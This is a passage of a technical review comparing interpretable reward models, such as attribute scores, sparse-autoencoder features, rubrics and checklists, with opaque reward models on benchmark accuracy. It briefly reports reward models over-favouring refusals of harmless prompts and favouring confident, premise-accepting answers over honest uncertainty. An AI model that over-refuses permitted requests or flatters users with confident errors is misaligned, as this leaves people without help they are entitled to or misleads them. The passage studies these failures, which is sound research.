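Readable rewards can be ambiguous in the same way. Suppose the more helpful response in every pair of a dataset is also the longer one. A formula that scores only helpfulness and one that scores only length would then have the same pairwise accuracy, but the first would train a policy to be helpful and the second would train it to write long responses. A person who can read the weights can at least tell which formula training produced.

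### Where the cost should be small and where it should be large

For matters of taste, such as length, tone and layout, a transparent reward model should lose little accuracy, because the labels are noisy and a few attributes may explain most of what is predictable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* offers some early support. In its study, 87 people compared answers to their own questions, written with and without personal details that an assistant had remembered. A logistic regression on about a dozen readable features, including the number of headings and the relevance of the remembered details, predicted 72.8% of clear preferences. Pretrained opaque reward models averaged 58.8%. However, the comparison used only 291 pairs, and the regression had the advantage of training on similar judgements from other participants, which the opaque models had not.

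Interpretable reward models should lose more accuracy when the preference depends on factual or mathematical correctness. A clear, polite and well-organised proof can still be ruined by one false step, so style is weak evidence of whether it is correct. A formula can include a correctness score, but whatever produces that score must be able to check the proof. If a program can do this, an interpretable reward model need not lose any accuracy.

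Correctness labels can also be made less noisy, which makes real differences between models easier to see. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) improved its instructions to annotators and raised unanimous agreement about whether answers were correct from 61% to 75%.

Opaque models may not be good at detecting errors either. Anthropic's reward model scored a confident answer about US elections that contained subtle errors much higher than an honest "I don't know". If interpretable and opaque models miss the same errors, the gap between them will be small even though neither is reliable.

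A fair test would train a transparent and an opaque model on the same pairs and report the accuracy gap separately for taste and for correctness, using checked answers to measure correctness. If the gap on checked mathematics were no larger than the gap on style, the expectation of a larger gap on correctness would be wrong. Existing agreement figures cannot replace this test. In HelpSteer3-Preference, kappa was about 0.90 for general, scientific and coding tasks, but the researchers had already removed the most disputed pairs.

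## The accuracy cost of rewards built from attribute scores and sparse features

On public benchmarks, reward models with a readable final step usually score as well as opaque ones, and often better. But most of these comparisons are biased towards the readable model, because it had extra training data or was compared with a weak opaque model. The comparison closest to a fair test kept the network fixed and changed only the inputs to the final step. Accuracy fell by between zero and about two percentage points, with the larger drop for the more readable inputs.

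### Attribute scores read from an opaque network

Wang and colleagues built ArmoRM, their attribute-score model, on top of an opaque reward model. This was a version of the eight-billion-parameter language model Llama-3 that others had already trained on human preferences. Wang and colleagues froze its weights and added three steps.

1. A linear regression turns the 4,096 numbers in the network's last layer into 19 predicted ratings. The ratings it learns from come from eight datasets with different judges, including about 200 people for one dataset and GPT-4 for another.
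2. The verbosity correction subtracts just enough from each of the other scores that they no longer rise or fall with verbosity on a reference dataset.
3. A small network called a gate reads the prompt and produces 19 weights, none negative, that sum to 1. It learned from about a million preference pairs through the Bradley-Terry formula.

Suppose a refusal scores 0.9 for safety and 0.2 for helpfulness, and a full answer scores 0.2 and 0.9. For a dangerous request, the gate might give safety a weight of 0.8 and helpfulness 0.2, so the refusal wins by 0.76 to 0.34. For a math question, the weights might be 0.1 and 0.9, so the full answer wins by 0.83 to 0.27.

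The decision-tree reward model that Min Li released in January 2025 replaces the weighted sum with a few yes-or-no tests. Li started from two opaque reward models from the developer Skywork, with 27 billion and 8 billion parameters, and refitted only the last layer of each to predict five ratings from the HelpSteer2 dataset: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each pair of responses, the model subtracts one response's ratings from the other's. A decision tree then applies at most three tests to the differences and gives the probability that people prefer the first response. In the larger model, the first test is on helpfulness.

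The natural comparison for each design is the opaque model that supplied its network. The table shows how many percentage points higher each readable model scored than that opaque model on RewardBench, a public collection of response pairs for testing reward models.

| Task | ArmoRM (8B) | Decision tree (27B) | Decision tree (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | −2.5 | +0.8 | +1.9 |
| Difficult chat | +11.7 | +1.5 | +1.1 |
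| Safety | +4.4 | +0.9 | +0.5 |
| Reasoning | +10.9 | +1.1 | +1.9 |
| **Overall** | **+5.4** | **+1.1** | **+1.4** |

ArmoRM scored 89.0 overall, and the model it was compared with scored 83.6. The larger tree scored 95.4 against 94.3, and the smaller one 94.5 against 93.1. The two trees ranked first and third in Li's table of leading models at the time.

These leads do not show that readability improves accuracy, because each readable model had an extra round of training that its opaque counterpart did not. ArmoRM's extra data included 80,000 pairs from a collection of checked mathematical solutions, and some of RewardBench's reasoning pairs come from the same collection. Wang and colleagues also list another opaque model based on Llama-3 8B, which takes both responses together and picks one. It scored 94.7 on reasoning, compared with 97.3 for ArmoRM and 86.4 for the opaque model in the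 table. Most of ArmoRM's lead on reasoning therefore didn't require named attributes. A fair comparison would use a model trained on the same ratings and pairs as ArmoRM but with an opaque final step.

The tree also differs from an ordinary reward model in that it compares two responses without giving either an overall score. Its choices can therefore be circular. Suppose a tree prefers the more helpful response if the helpfulness scores differ by more than 0.03, and otherwise prefers the shorter one. Responses A, B and C score 2.00, 2.02 and 2.04 for helpfulness, and A is the shortest and C the longest. A beats B and B beats C, because each is shorter, but C beats A, because it is more helpful by 0.04. Giving each response a single score cannot reproduce these choices, so a developer training a policy on the tree would need a further rule, such as comparing every response with a fixed reference.

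### Sparse features at the middle of the network

SARM, the sparse-autoencoder model of Zhang and colleagues, needs no attribute ratings and learns from comparisons alone. The researchers built it in three stages.

First, they ran Llama-3 on 50 million passages of web text and recorded the activity at its middle layer at the end of sentences. They trained a sparse autoencoder on these records. If x is the recorded activity, the encoder computes

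z = TopK(W(x − b)),

where W and b are learned and TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero. A decoder rebuilds x from z, and training reduces the squared error of the rebuilt version. For the 8B model, z has 65,536 entries, of which at most 192 are active for any one text.

Next, they threw away every layer above the middle, attached the encoder in their place and froze it. Finally, they fitted the reward

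r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … 

to 80,000 preference pairs with the usual Bradley-Terry loss, adjusting both the weights and the layers below the encoder. GPT-4o then named the features by reading passages that activated them. A feature it associated with calculations and programming has a weight of +0.00080, and one it associated with offensive language has a weight of −0.00083.

Zhang and colleagues tested SARM on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. On most of its tasks a model must pick the best of four responses, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. The version built from the 8B model is called SARM-4B because it has about four billion parameters left after the cut.

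| Task | SARM-4B | SARM-4B with a random encoder | Skywork 8B (opaque) | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 68.5 | 65.7 | 69.7 | 65.7 |
| Precise instructions | 42.5 | 38.4 | 40.6 | 41.9 |
| Mathematics | 63.9 | 64.5 | 60.1 | 66.1 |
| Safety | 91.3 | 88.9 | 94.2 | 82.2 |
| Focus (staying on topic) | 96.0 | 88.2 | 94.1 | 76.6 |
| Ties (several equally good answers) | 79.6 | 64.9 | 71.7 | 66.3 |
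| **Overall** | **73.6** | **68.4** | **71.8** | **66.5** |

SARM-4B had the highest overall score in the comparison, which included GPT-4.1 at 72.3. Zhang and colleagues took the other scores from the benchmark's leaderboard, and newer models may have since overtaken them all. Most of SARM's lead over Skywork comes from the ties task. Without it, the average lead falls from about 1.9 points to 0.7.

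The readable models, SARM and ArmoRM, both beat Skywork on mathematics, although the task has only 183 prompts and SARM's lead amounts to seven answers. On factuality, SARM was 1.2 points behind Skywork and ArmoRM was 4.0 behind. Size seems to matter more than readability here, since GPT-4.1 scored 82.9 and an opaque model with 70 billion parameters scored 80.8. ArmoRM's largest losses to Skywork were on focus and safety rather than on mathematics and factuality, where correctness matters most. But the two models were trained on different data, so the gaps may have nothing to do with their final steps.

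Skywork is a closer match for SARM because its developers published the preference pairs that Zhang and colleagues used. But Skywork keeps all its layers, while SARM is cut off at a middle layer. To isolate the effect of the sparse features, the comparison would also need an opaque model cut off at the same layer, with an ordinary linear head trained on the same pairs. If that model scored 75, the sparse features would have lowered the score by 1.4 points, but if it scored 70, they would have raised it by 3.6.

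The nearest substitute is a test that replaced the trained encoder with a random one of the same size. This lowered the overall score by 5.2 points, so SARM benefits from what the autoencoder learned, although the random encoder did slightly better on mathematics. The drop doesn't measure how much accuracy SARM loses by being transparent, because an ordinary opaque model wouldn't have to pass its information through a randomly initialised layer.

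Tests on a smaller, 28-layer Llama model give some idea of the cut's effect. Zhang and colleagues placed the encoder at five depths. The overall score rose from 36.2 at layer 7 to 53.6 at layer 10 and 62.5 at layer 14, the midpoint, but changed little after that, with 64.2 at layer 21 and 62.9 at layer 28. The middle layers therefore hold most of the information this kind of reward uses. An opaque model might also lose little when cut in half, but Zhang and colleagues did not train one.

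They also varied the number of features that can be active at once, which affects how much a person has to read. Cutting that number from 240 to 48 lowered the smaller model's score only from 62.9 to 62.0, but 48 terms is still a lot to read for one reward score.

The readable head allows direct edits. Zhang and colleagues found the feature most closely associated with safe responses and multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores for safe responses to safety prompts rose clearly, while scores for the other responses in RewardBench 2, including unsafe responses to the same prompts, hardly changed. Part of this result is guaranteed, because changing a weight has no effect on a text where the feature is inactive. The test also shows that the feature is mostly inactive or weak on those other responses. It does not show whether the edited model ranks responses more accurately.

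### Two kinds of input from the same layer

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, ran the comparison that SARM lacks, although their final step is harder to interpret. They left the language model Gemma-2 9B unchanged and trained only a small reward head on the activity at one of its layers. One version of the head received the layer's full activity, as an opaque model would, and another received 256 numbers derived from a sparse autoencoder.

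To choose these numbers, the researchers counted how often each sparse feature was active in preferred and in rejected responses. They kept the 128 that leaned most towards preferred responses and the 128 that leaned most towards rejected ones. Each feature has a direction, the pattern of activity that the decoder adds when the feature is active. SparseRM measures how far the layer's activity points along each of the 256 directions and passes the results to the reward head. In a third version, the head instead received the strengths of the selected features, most of which are zero for any one response.

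| Input to the reward head | Safety | Adversarial prompts | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full activity (opaque) | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| Position along 256 chosen directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Strengths of the sparse features | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |

Using the chosen directions lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 points, or three pairs in a thousand. Using the feature strengths lowered it by about two points on every task. The strengths are easier to interpret because a zero means that a feature did not affect the score, whereas every response has some position along every direction.

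SparseRM feeds its feature strengths into a reward head that is a small neural network with 512 hidden units, so it is not transparent in the way that SARM is. A reader cannot work out the reward by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results. A weighted sum might lose more accuracy. The high scores also suggest that these tasks are easier than predicting ordinary chat preferences, where no model could come close to 94%.

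### Safety rules and added signals

Some other favourable results look weaker after a check of the baseline. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, introduced ENCORE, which scores each response on ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination, and combines the scores with fixed weights. The weights come from the spread of each rule's scores. For a rule with entropy H, a measure that is highest when all scores are equally common, the weight is proportional to

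e^(−H/2).

If one rule has an entropy of 1 and another has an entropy of 3, their shares are 73% and 27%. The researchers chose this formula because rules with more evenly spread scores predicted human choices less well. On their combined dataset, the correlation between entropy and accuracy across the ten rules was −0.93.

ENCORE scored 88.5% on RewardBench's safety pairs. An opaque model with the same starting weights and training pairs scored 82.7%. The main difference was on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, where the opaque model preferred the helpful answer 60.0% of the time and ENCORE 72.4%. Training on safety pairs had apparently taught the opaque model to favour refusals too often.

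Both models started from a released Skywork model, but the paper does not specify which version. In Min Li's results, the second version of Skywork's 8B model scored 92.7% on the same safety category without this extra training. If that was the starting point, training on safety pairs lowered the opaque model's score by ten points, and ENCORE's score also fell, though by less. In that case, a developer who wanted the highest safety score would have done better to use the original Skywork model without further training.

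ENCORE compares ways of weighting the same ten rule scores. Equal weights gave 85.5% accuracy, and a gate like ArmoRM's, which changes the weights for every prompt, gave 86.0%. In this test, ENCORE's fixed weights were more accurate than either, and they are also easier to read than the gate's.

Oprea and Bâra report a much larger gain on HH-RLHF from a hybrid model that combines a language model with signals for length, toxicity, refusal and similarity. Their best model's pairwise accuracy rose from 72% to 83%. Toxicity alone raised it to 78% and similarity alone to 77%. However, the language model still supplies most of the score and interacts with the added signals, so the result is not a transparent reward. The comparison measures what readable inputs can add to an opaque model, not how much accuracy is lost by removing the opaque part.

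The size of the gain is also hard to explain, because the signals barely differ between preferred and rejected responses. Preferred responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, about 72–73% of each group counted as refusals, and the two groups were almost equally similar to the prompt. The signals might work mainly in combination, but an 11-point gain from them still needs replication. The ten baselines were also older or smaller models, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and some were designed for search rather than for ranking responses, so a stronger model might gain less.

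### Whether the names fit the scores

A readable sum of scores is useful only if the scores' names are accurate. ArmoRM has 19 named scores, but they contain far fewer separate measurements. In an informal analysis of 1,600 responses from HH-RLHF, the 19 scores formed about five groups, and the scores within each group rose and fell together. Of the 171 pairs, 25 had a correlation stronger than 0.7.

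Wang and colleagues built in some of this overlap. They kept two helpfulness scores, one learned from people's ratings and one from GPT-4's, and treated correctness and truthfulness as separate attributes because different judges had rated them under different instructions. Good responses also tend to be good in several ways, so even perfectly accurate scores would be correlated.

The overlap makes the weights harder to interpret. If two scores are always equal, weights of 0.5 and 0.1 produce the same reward as weights of 0.1 and 0.5, but a reader would draw opposite conclusions about which attribute matters more. When the scores are nearly equal, many different sets of weights will fit the preferences almost equally well, which is another example of the Rashomon effect.

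Some of ArmoRM's scores match their names better than others. An informal test used pairs of responses from HelpSteer2 in which people's ratings differed by at least two points on one attribute and by no more than one point on the rest. ArmoRM's verbosity score identified the more verbose response in 95% of 200 pairs. Its helpfulness score identified the more helpful response in only 67% of 200 pairs, and four of its other scores did slightly better at this. The difference is not surprising, because verbosity is easy to see in a text, whereas helpfulness depends on what the person needed.

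Sparse features have a different problem, because nobody chooses in advance what they will measure. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that training an autoencoder does not guarantee features that match human concepts, and the names in their own examples can be loose. GPT-4o described one feature as "ethical considerations", but the passages that activate it include a stock offer to answer further questions. Another feature, supposedly about derogatory or offensive content, is active on a mild joke about tourists in a bar. A sentence about reusable computer code activates both the feature for calculations and programming and a feature for general advice.

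Reward training may also have changed what the features respond to. The autoencoder learned to separate the activity of the original Llama model into features, but the layers below it then continued to change. GPT-4o named the features after reward training, so the names at least describe the finished model, but nothing in that training kept each feature to a single meaning.

### How leakage buys accuracy

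A named score can carry information beyond what its name describes. Researchers call this concept leakage, mainly in work on concept bottleneck models, which make predictions only from a set of named scores. Leakage often improves a model's accuracy, and therefore its benchmark results.

Suppose people prefer the more helpful of two responses, and the warmer one when both are equally helpful. A reward model scores helpfulness but not warmth. If the helpfulness score measured only helpfulness, the model could only pick at random between equally helpful responses and would be right half the time. If the score also rises a little with warmth, say to 3.1 for the warm response and 3.0 for the cold one, the model gets all these pairs right. But anyone who reads the result will conclude that the warm response won because it was more helpful. A designer who wants to stop rewarding warmth also can't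 do so by setting its weight to zero, because warmth has no weight of its own.

Attribute models such as ArmoRM are especially open to this, because their scores come from a network that had already learned to predict preferences. Let h be the network's final activity and aₖ the fitted coefficients for attribute k, so that the attribute score is aₖ·h. The reward for a given prompt is then

w₁(a₁·h) + … + w₁₉(a₁₉·h) = (w₁a₁ + … + w₁₉a₁₉)·h.

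The right-hand side is a single weighted sum of unnamed quantities, which is also what an opaque linear head computes. Correcting for verbosity changes only the coefficients. The named scores limit which weighted sums are possible, but this may hardly matter if one of the permitted sums is close to the opaque model's. That is likely, because helpfulness ratings and overall preferences measure much the same thing. The helpfulness regression can therefore score well by largely reproducing the opaque reward and labeling it "helpfulness".

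Min Li's larger tree provides some evidence of this. Its first split depends on helpfulness differences of about 0.03, far less than one point on the raters' scale. No rater could confirm that one response is 0.03 points more helpful than another. The difference may reflect real helpfulness, but it could equally come from anything else in the network that correlates with high ratings.

When Liu and colleagues replaced their 256 chosen directions with random ones, accuracy fell only from 94.4% to 93.0% on safety, from 90.2% to 88.0% on adversarial prompts and from 93.6% to 90.7% on truthfulness. On safety and truthfulness, accuracy with random directions was within 0.7 points of accuracy with the sparse feature strengths, the inputs that can most plausibly be given a meaning. Random directions have no nameable meaning, yet together they retain most of the information the reward head uses.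 High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the chosen directions mean what their labels suggest.

SARM has another route for leakage, because training on preference pairs changes the layers below its encoder. In ArmoRM, the preference pairs can't alter the attribute scores, because the regression learns only to match ratings and the network is frozen. If making SARM's "ethical considerations" feature respond to polite closings improves the fit, training will push the feature that way, whatever GPT-4o later names it. SARM's frozen encoder limits this but does not prevent it.

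Researchers could estimate the effect of leakage by rounding each attribute score to the whole points that human raters use, then refitting the weights and measuring accuracy again. Rounding would also remove some real differences in quality, so the drop in accuracy would overstate the leakage. A stricter test would replace the network's scores with fresh human ratings of each attribute, averaged over several raters to reduce noise. If the readable formula then matched the opaque model's accuracy, the named attributes would be enough to explain that accuracy. If it fell well short, the earlier accuracy must have come partly from information that the attribute names don't describe, and benchmark scores for these models would understate how much accuracy a fully transparent reward loses.

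## The accuracy cost of rewards written as criteria in plain language

A rubric leaves less room for leakage than a named score does, because each criterion is a sentence stating what to look for. On held-out comparisons, rubrics have matched some opaque reward models but fallen short of the strongest. Policies trained on rubrics have often done as well as or better than policies trained on opaque rewards. But a language model usually decides whether a response meets each criterion, and nobody can read how it decides.

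### How a rubric becomes a number

The model that applies a rubric is called the verifier. It marks each criterion 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn the marks into a reward with the formula

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ),

where each c is a mark and each w a weight. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, however long the rubric is.

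Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and those about common pitfalls 0.9. One prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the safe first dose is about 150. Suppose a response reads: "The full correction is 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq. Give 150 mEq over the first four hours."

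| Criterion | Weight | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the right formula | 1.0 | 1 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | 1 |
| Shows the calculation | 0.7 | 1 |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood readings | 0.7 | 0 |
| Interprets the base deficit | 0.3 | 0 |
| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | 0 |

The response meets criteria worth 2.7 of the total weight of 5.3, so its reward is 0.51. Adding a sentence to explain that the full amount could overcorrect the acidity would meet two more criteria and raise the reward to 0.81. A response that met every criterion except the correct dose would also score 0.81. In a weighted sum, calling a criterion "essential" only gives it more weight, so a dangerous answer can make up the lost points by meeting other criteria.

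This rubric fits a single prompt. Gunjal and colleagues also tried a general rubric, which applies the same four criteria to every prompt: correct, complete, concise and useful. A person can read a general rubric in a minute and dispute its criteria, but it can't include details specific to one prompt, such as 150 mEq. Prompt-specific rubrics can, but nobody will read them all. The medical training set has about 20,000 prompts, for which a language model wrote about 155,000 criteria from reference answers. A person can check why any one response got its score, but can't easily tell what the reward encourages overall.

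Gunjal and colleagues also tested a version without the arithmetic, in which the verifier receives all the criteria and gives the response one overall rating from 1 to 10. A reader knows what the verifier was told to consider but not how much each criterion counted.

### Searching for the rubric that best imitates an opaque reward model

If a rubric could reproduce an opaque reward model's choices exactly, writing the reward in words would lose no accuracy. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ARGO, OpenAI's method for approximating a reward model with a rubric. A fixed language model, acting as judge, reads a rubric and two responses and gives the probability that the first is better. ARGO searches for the rubric that minimizes the KL divergence, a measure of how far the judge's probabilities are from the reward model's. If the reward model gives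 the first response an 80% chance of being better, the divergence is zero when the judge also gives 80%, 0.19 when it gives 50%, and 0.83 when it gives 20%.

A second language model writes the candidate rubrics. The judge applies each candidate to a set of training pairs, and reinforcement learning makes the second model more likely to write rubrics like those that matched best. ARGO then rewrites that model's prompt to include lessons from earlier attempts and repeats the cycle.

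The rubrics reached about 76% accuracy on held-out comparisons from a population resembling ordinary ChatGPT users. When Sodhi and colleagues trained rubrics on the users' own choices instead of the reward model's, accuracy was about 64%. They suggest that the reward model smooths over noise in human choices and so gives the search a cleaner target. They don't say which labels they used to test the second set of rubrics. If they tested against users' choices, noise in those choices could also explain the gap. For example, if a random quarter of users' choices were the opposite of the reward model's, a rubric that agreed with the reward model 76% of the time would agree with users only 63% of the time.

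With 76% agreement, the rubric and the reward model disagree on 24% of pairs, and on each of those exactly one of them matches the human choice. If people sided with the reward model on 60% of those pairs, the rubric would be 4.8 points less accurate at predicting human choices. The most it could lose is 24 points, if people always sided with the reward model. Any measured loss could overstate what a rubric has to lose, since the search may have missed a better rubric and the judge may have misapplied this one. Opaque reward models also disagree with one another. Gaebler and colleagues found that, on prompts that set helpfulness against harm, their constitution-based rubric agreed with opaque reward models about as often as those models agreed among themselves, for two of the three language models they tested.

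However, the 24% describes a rubric together with its judge. A judge that already shares many of the reward model's preferences can use them to fill gaps in the rubric, so the rubric alone may leave out more.

The best rubrics also became less explicit during the search. For a second population, experts who knew OpenAI's policies better, early rubrics had rules such as capping the overall score at 3 for an invented citation. Later ones weighted each category, such as 30% for fulfilling the task and 20% for accuracy. The last and most accurate rubrics dropped most of the caps and weights and largely left the judge to combine the criteria. Sodhi and colleagues found the earlier rules brittle and easy to misapply. Some of the agreement therefore came from giving up a readable way of combining the criteria.

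The rubrics still revealed preferences that had been hard to see. A top-scoring rubric for ordinary users listed usable content such as code, names or steps second, calling it "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies", and listed accuracy fourth. According to the rubric, the reward model also gave higher scores to responses that accepted the user's premise and answered confidently, and might penalise caution. The experts' rubric listed factual accuracy second and penalised invented details and false claims to have done something, such as sending an email. The two groups saw different prompts and responses, so their tastes may not explain every difference between the rubrics. In a separate test on web pages, the reward model gave a higher score to a page with a better layout even though its buttons were broken.

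### Recovering principles from human choices

Other methods start from people's choices. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to propose principles that would explain each choice, one pair at a time. A program then groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, and tests these on all the training pairs. The principles with the highest number of correct predictions minus incorrect ones form a short "constitution", which a language model uses to judge new pairs.

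With 65 training pairs, GPT-4o guided by a constitution matched the majority human choice on 68.5% of held-out pairs. PairRM, a small opaque reward model tuned on the same data, reached 69.2%. With only 65 test pairs, that gap is less than one pair. But GPT-4o did better without a constitution, at 72.6%. Findeis and colleagues think the constitution made it focus on a few principles instead of using a more nuanced understanding. The four-point drop is a rough measure of what a short list of principles leaves out, though results varied by about three points between runs.

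When every label was reversed, so that the "preferred" response was the one people had rejected, GPT-4o scored 66.4% with a constitution and 26.9% without, so the written principles clearly affected its judgements. The tuned PairRM reached only 38.5%, because 65 examples weren't enough to overturn its earlier training. Written principles may therefore lose the least accuracy when data are scarce and the preferences are unusual.

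In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) add a step that checks whether each draft rubric picks the preferred response in its own pair. If it doesn't, a language model revises it and tries again. The method, called Auto-Rubric, then selects criteria that differ as much as possible in meaning and arranges them under five headings. It needed 70 preference pairs. On RewardBench 2, the language model Qwen3-8B scored 80.9% with the resulting rubric, compared with 78.2% for an opaque Skywork reward model built on the same language model and trained on 26 million pairs.

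That comparison overstates the rubric's effect. Qwen3-8B scored 74.4% with no rubric, so most of its ability to judge responses came from its own training rather than from the 70 pairs. The best opaque model in the comparison, another Skywork model of similar size but built on Llama, scored 86.5%, 5.6 points higher than Qwen3-8B with the rubric. The rubric also helped a stronger judge much less, raising Claude 4 Sonnet's score from 86.7% to 86.9%.

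In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) convert each response in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one embedding from the other. A sparse autoencoder turns the difference into 32 features, about four of which are active for any pair. A language model names the features, and a logistic regression uses them to predict which response was chosen. Across seven datasets, the average AUC was 0.672, compared with 0.766 for an opaque reward model fine-tuned from a three-billion-parameter Llama.

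| Method | Measure | Readable | Opaque reward model | Judge without criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findeis and colleagues | Accuracy, 65 pairs | 68.5% | 69.2% | 72.6% |
| Xie and colleagues | RewardBench 2 | 80.9% | 78.2% and 86.5% | 74.4% |
| Movva and colleagues | AUC, seven datasets | 0.672 | 0.766 | – |

Movva and colleagues calculated that the features kept on average 67% of the opaque model's advantage over guessing. They had removed questions with objectively correct answers, so this loss occurred on matters of taste, where one might have expected it to be small. The features kept 84% of the advantage of an opaque regression on the same embeddings, so much of the loss came from the embeddings themselves, not from turning them into named features. Using up to 128 features didn't improve the predictions.

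The named features show conflicts between datasets that an accuracy figure does not. With length held constant, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points among users of LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). In Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points. A reward model trained on both datasets would learn from contradictory examples. In 60% of the cases checked, at least one active feature also matched the annotator's written explanation, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

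None of this proves that people used these principles, because very different constitutions can fit the same choices equally well, as Findeis and colleagues point out and the Rashomon effect would suggest.

### Policies trained on written criteria

Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, by reinforcement learning. They tested it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark for which physicians wrote the grading criteria.

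| What the verifier used to score responses in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Its own overall impression | 23.9% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

The rubric added about eight points when no reference answer was available and four when one was. HealthBench scores responses with rubrics, so it may favour policies trained with rubrics. The gain was smaller on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, where rubric training beat training on overall impressions by a relative margin of up to 7%.

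The rubric results in the table come from the version in which the verifier gives one overall rating. This version did best overall, ahead of the weighted sum. The general rubric of four criteria did worse than prompt-specific rubrics. In a separate test, removing the labels that marked criteria as essential or optional did not lower the score, which was 38.8% without the labels and 37.2% with them. Gunjal and colleagues did not train a policy on an ordinary reward model, so these results show what criteria add to a prompted verifier but not what a developer would lose by giving up an opaque reward.

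Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) did make that comparison in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. A 72-billion-parameter model wrote a checklist for each of 130,000 instructions after seeing several responses of varying quality and listing ways they could fail. The same model scored two new responses on each item from 0 to 100, with a short program contributing to the score where code could check the item, such as whether a text contains a given word. The researchers took the response with the higher weighted average as the better one. They then trained an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on these pairs by direct preference optimisation, which makes the better response in each pair more probable without a separate reinforcement learning stage. For the baselines, they used other rewards to choose the better response.

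| Source of the preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork 27B (opaque) | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | **55.1** | **44.8** |
| ArmoRM (attribute scores) | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| 72B model, no checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| 72B model with checklist | **78.6** | **84.1** | **75.3** | 54.6 | 36.2 |

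The first three benchmarks test whether a model follows detailed instructions, and the checklist did best on all three. The last two count wins against another model's responses to more general requests. The opaque reward did better on these, by half a point on Arena-Hard and by nearly nine on AlpacaEval. A checklist drawn from an instruction covers what the instruction asks for, but it may miss qualities that people like and don't request. The size of the verifier doesn't explain the checklist's success, because the same 72-billion-parameter model did worse on every benchmark without a checklist.

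The checklist reward was nevertheless much less accurate on RewardBench. It scored 88.5% on reasoning to Skywork's 98.1%, and 80.7% on difficult chat to Skywork's 89.9%. On safety, which Viswanathan and colleagues had not designed it for, it scored 71.4% to Skywork's 93.0%. A developer choosing between them by pairwise accuracy would have picked Skywork and trained a model that was worse at following instructions.

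Xie and colleagues trained the same starting model on pairs labelled with their general rubric. The resulting model won 54.2% of Arena-Hard comparisons, close to the 55.1% won by the model trained on Skywork. After a statistical adjustment for style, including length, the rubric-trained model won 57.0% and the Skywork-trained model won 50.3%, so the rubric-trained model's success depended less on style. But they took the Skywork figures from Viswanathan and colleagues, so differences in training could explain part of the gap.

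### The opaque verifier behind readable criteria

A verifier needs little judgement to apply a narrow criterion such as "recommends about 150 mEq over four hours", and a person can check the resulting mark in seconds. A broad criterion such as "is accurate and well reasoned" is just as easy to read, but applying it takes most of the judgement that an opaque reward model would need. If a rubric is made of broad criteria, a reader can't see why the verifier gave each mark. Narrow criteria are more transparent, but a developer needs many more of them to assess the same qualities.

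On individual criteria, verifiers can agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), which grades software specifications, a single verifier judgement matched a human reviewer on 89.9% of criteria, and two human reviewers matched on 89.6%. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports 89.3% agreement on 664 items from training runs, although two of its authors supplied the human marks. Results are worse on harder material. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that even advanced models were substantially noisy when checking detailed criteria for research and coding tasks.

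Small error rates add up across a rubric's criteria. If a verifier has an independent 10% chance of getting each mark wrong, 52% of responses scored on seven criteria will have at least one wrong mark. At a 4% error rate, 25% will. In the bicarbonate example, a wrong mark on an essential criterion would change the reward by 0.19.

A verifier can repeat the same mistake every time, so consistent marks may still be wrong. In *Rubricon* (2026), GPT-5 mini's marks agreed on 97.2% of criteria across eight repeated runs, but that agreement doesn't show how many of the marks were correct. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics without using human labels made language models agree more with one another but no more with people. A developer therefore needs some human marks to check a verifier against.

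Checking every criterion can take far longer than training the policy. Viswanathan and colleagues averaged 25 scores for each checklist item. Grading took 92 hours on eight H100 processors, while training the policy on the resulting pairs took about three. Using five scores per item cut grading to 40 hours but made the gains on FollowBench less consistent. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* found that marking several criteria in one request also saves computing but lowers accuracy. Small runs can still be cheap. *Autorubric* (2026) puts the verifier's cost at about $12 for 50 training steps on some 320 prompts, averaging seven criteria each.

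## How well accuracy on held-out comparisons predicts the trained model

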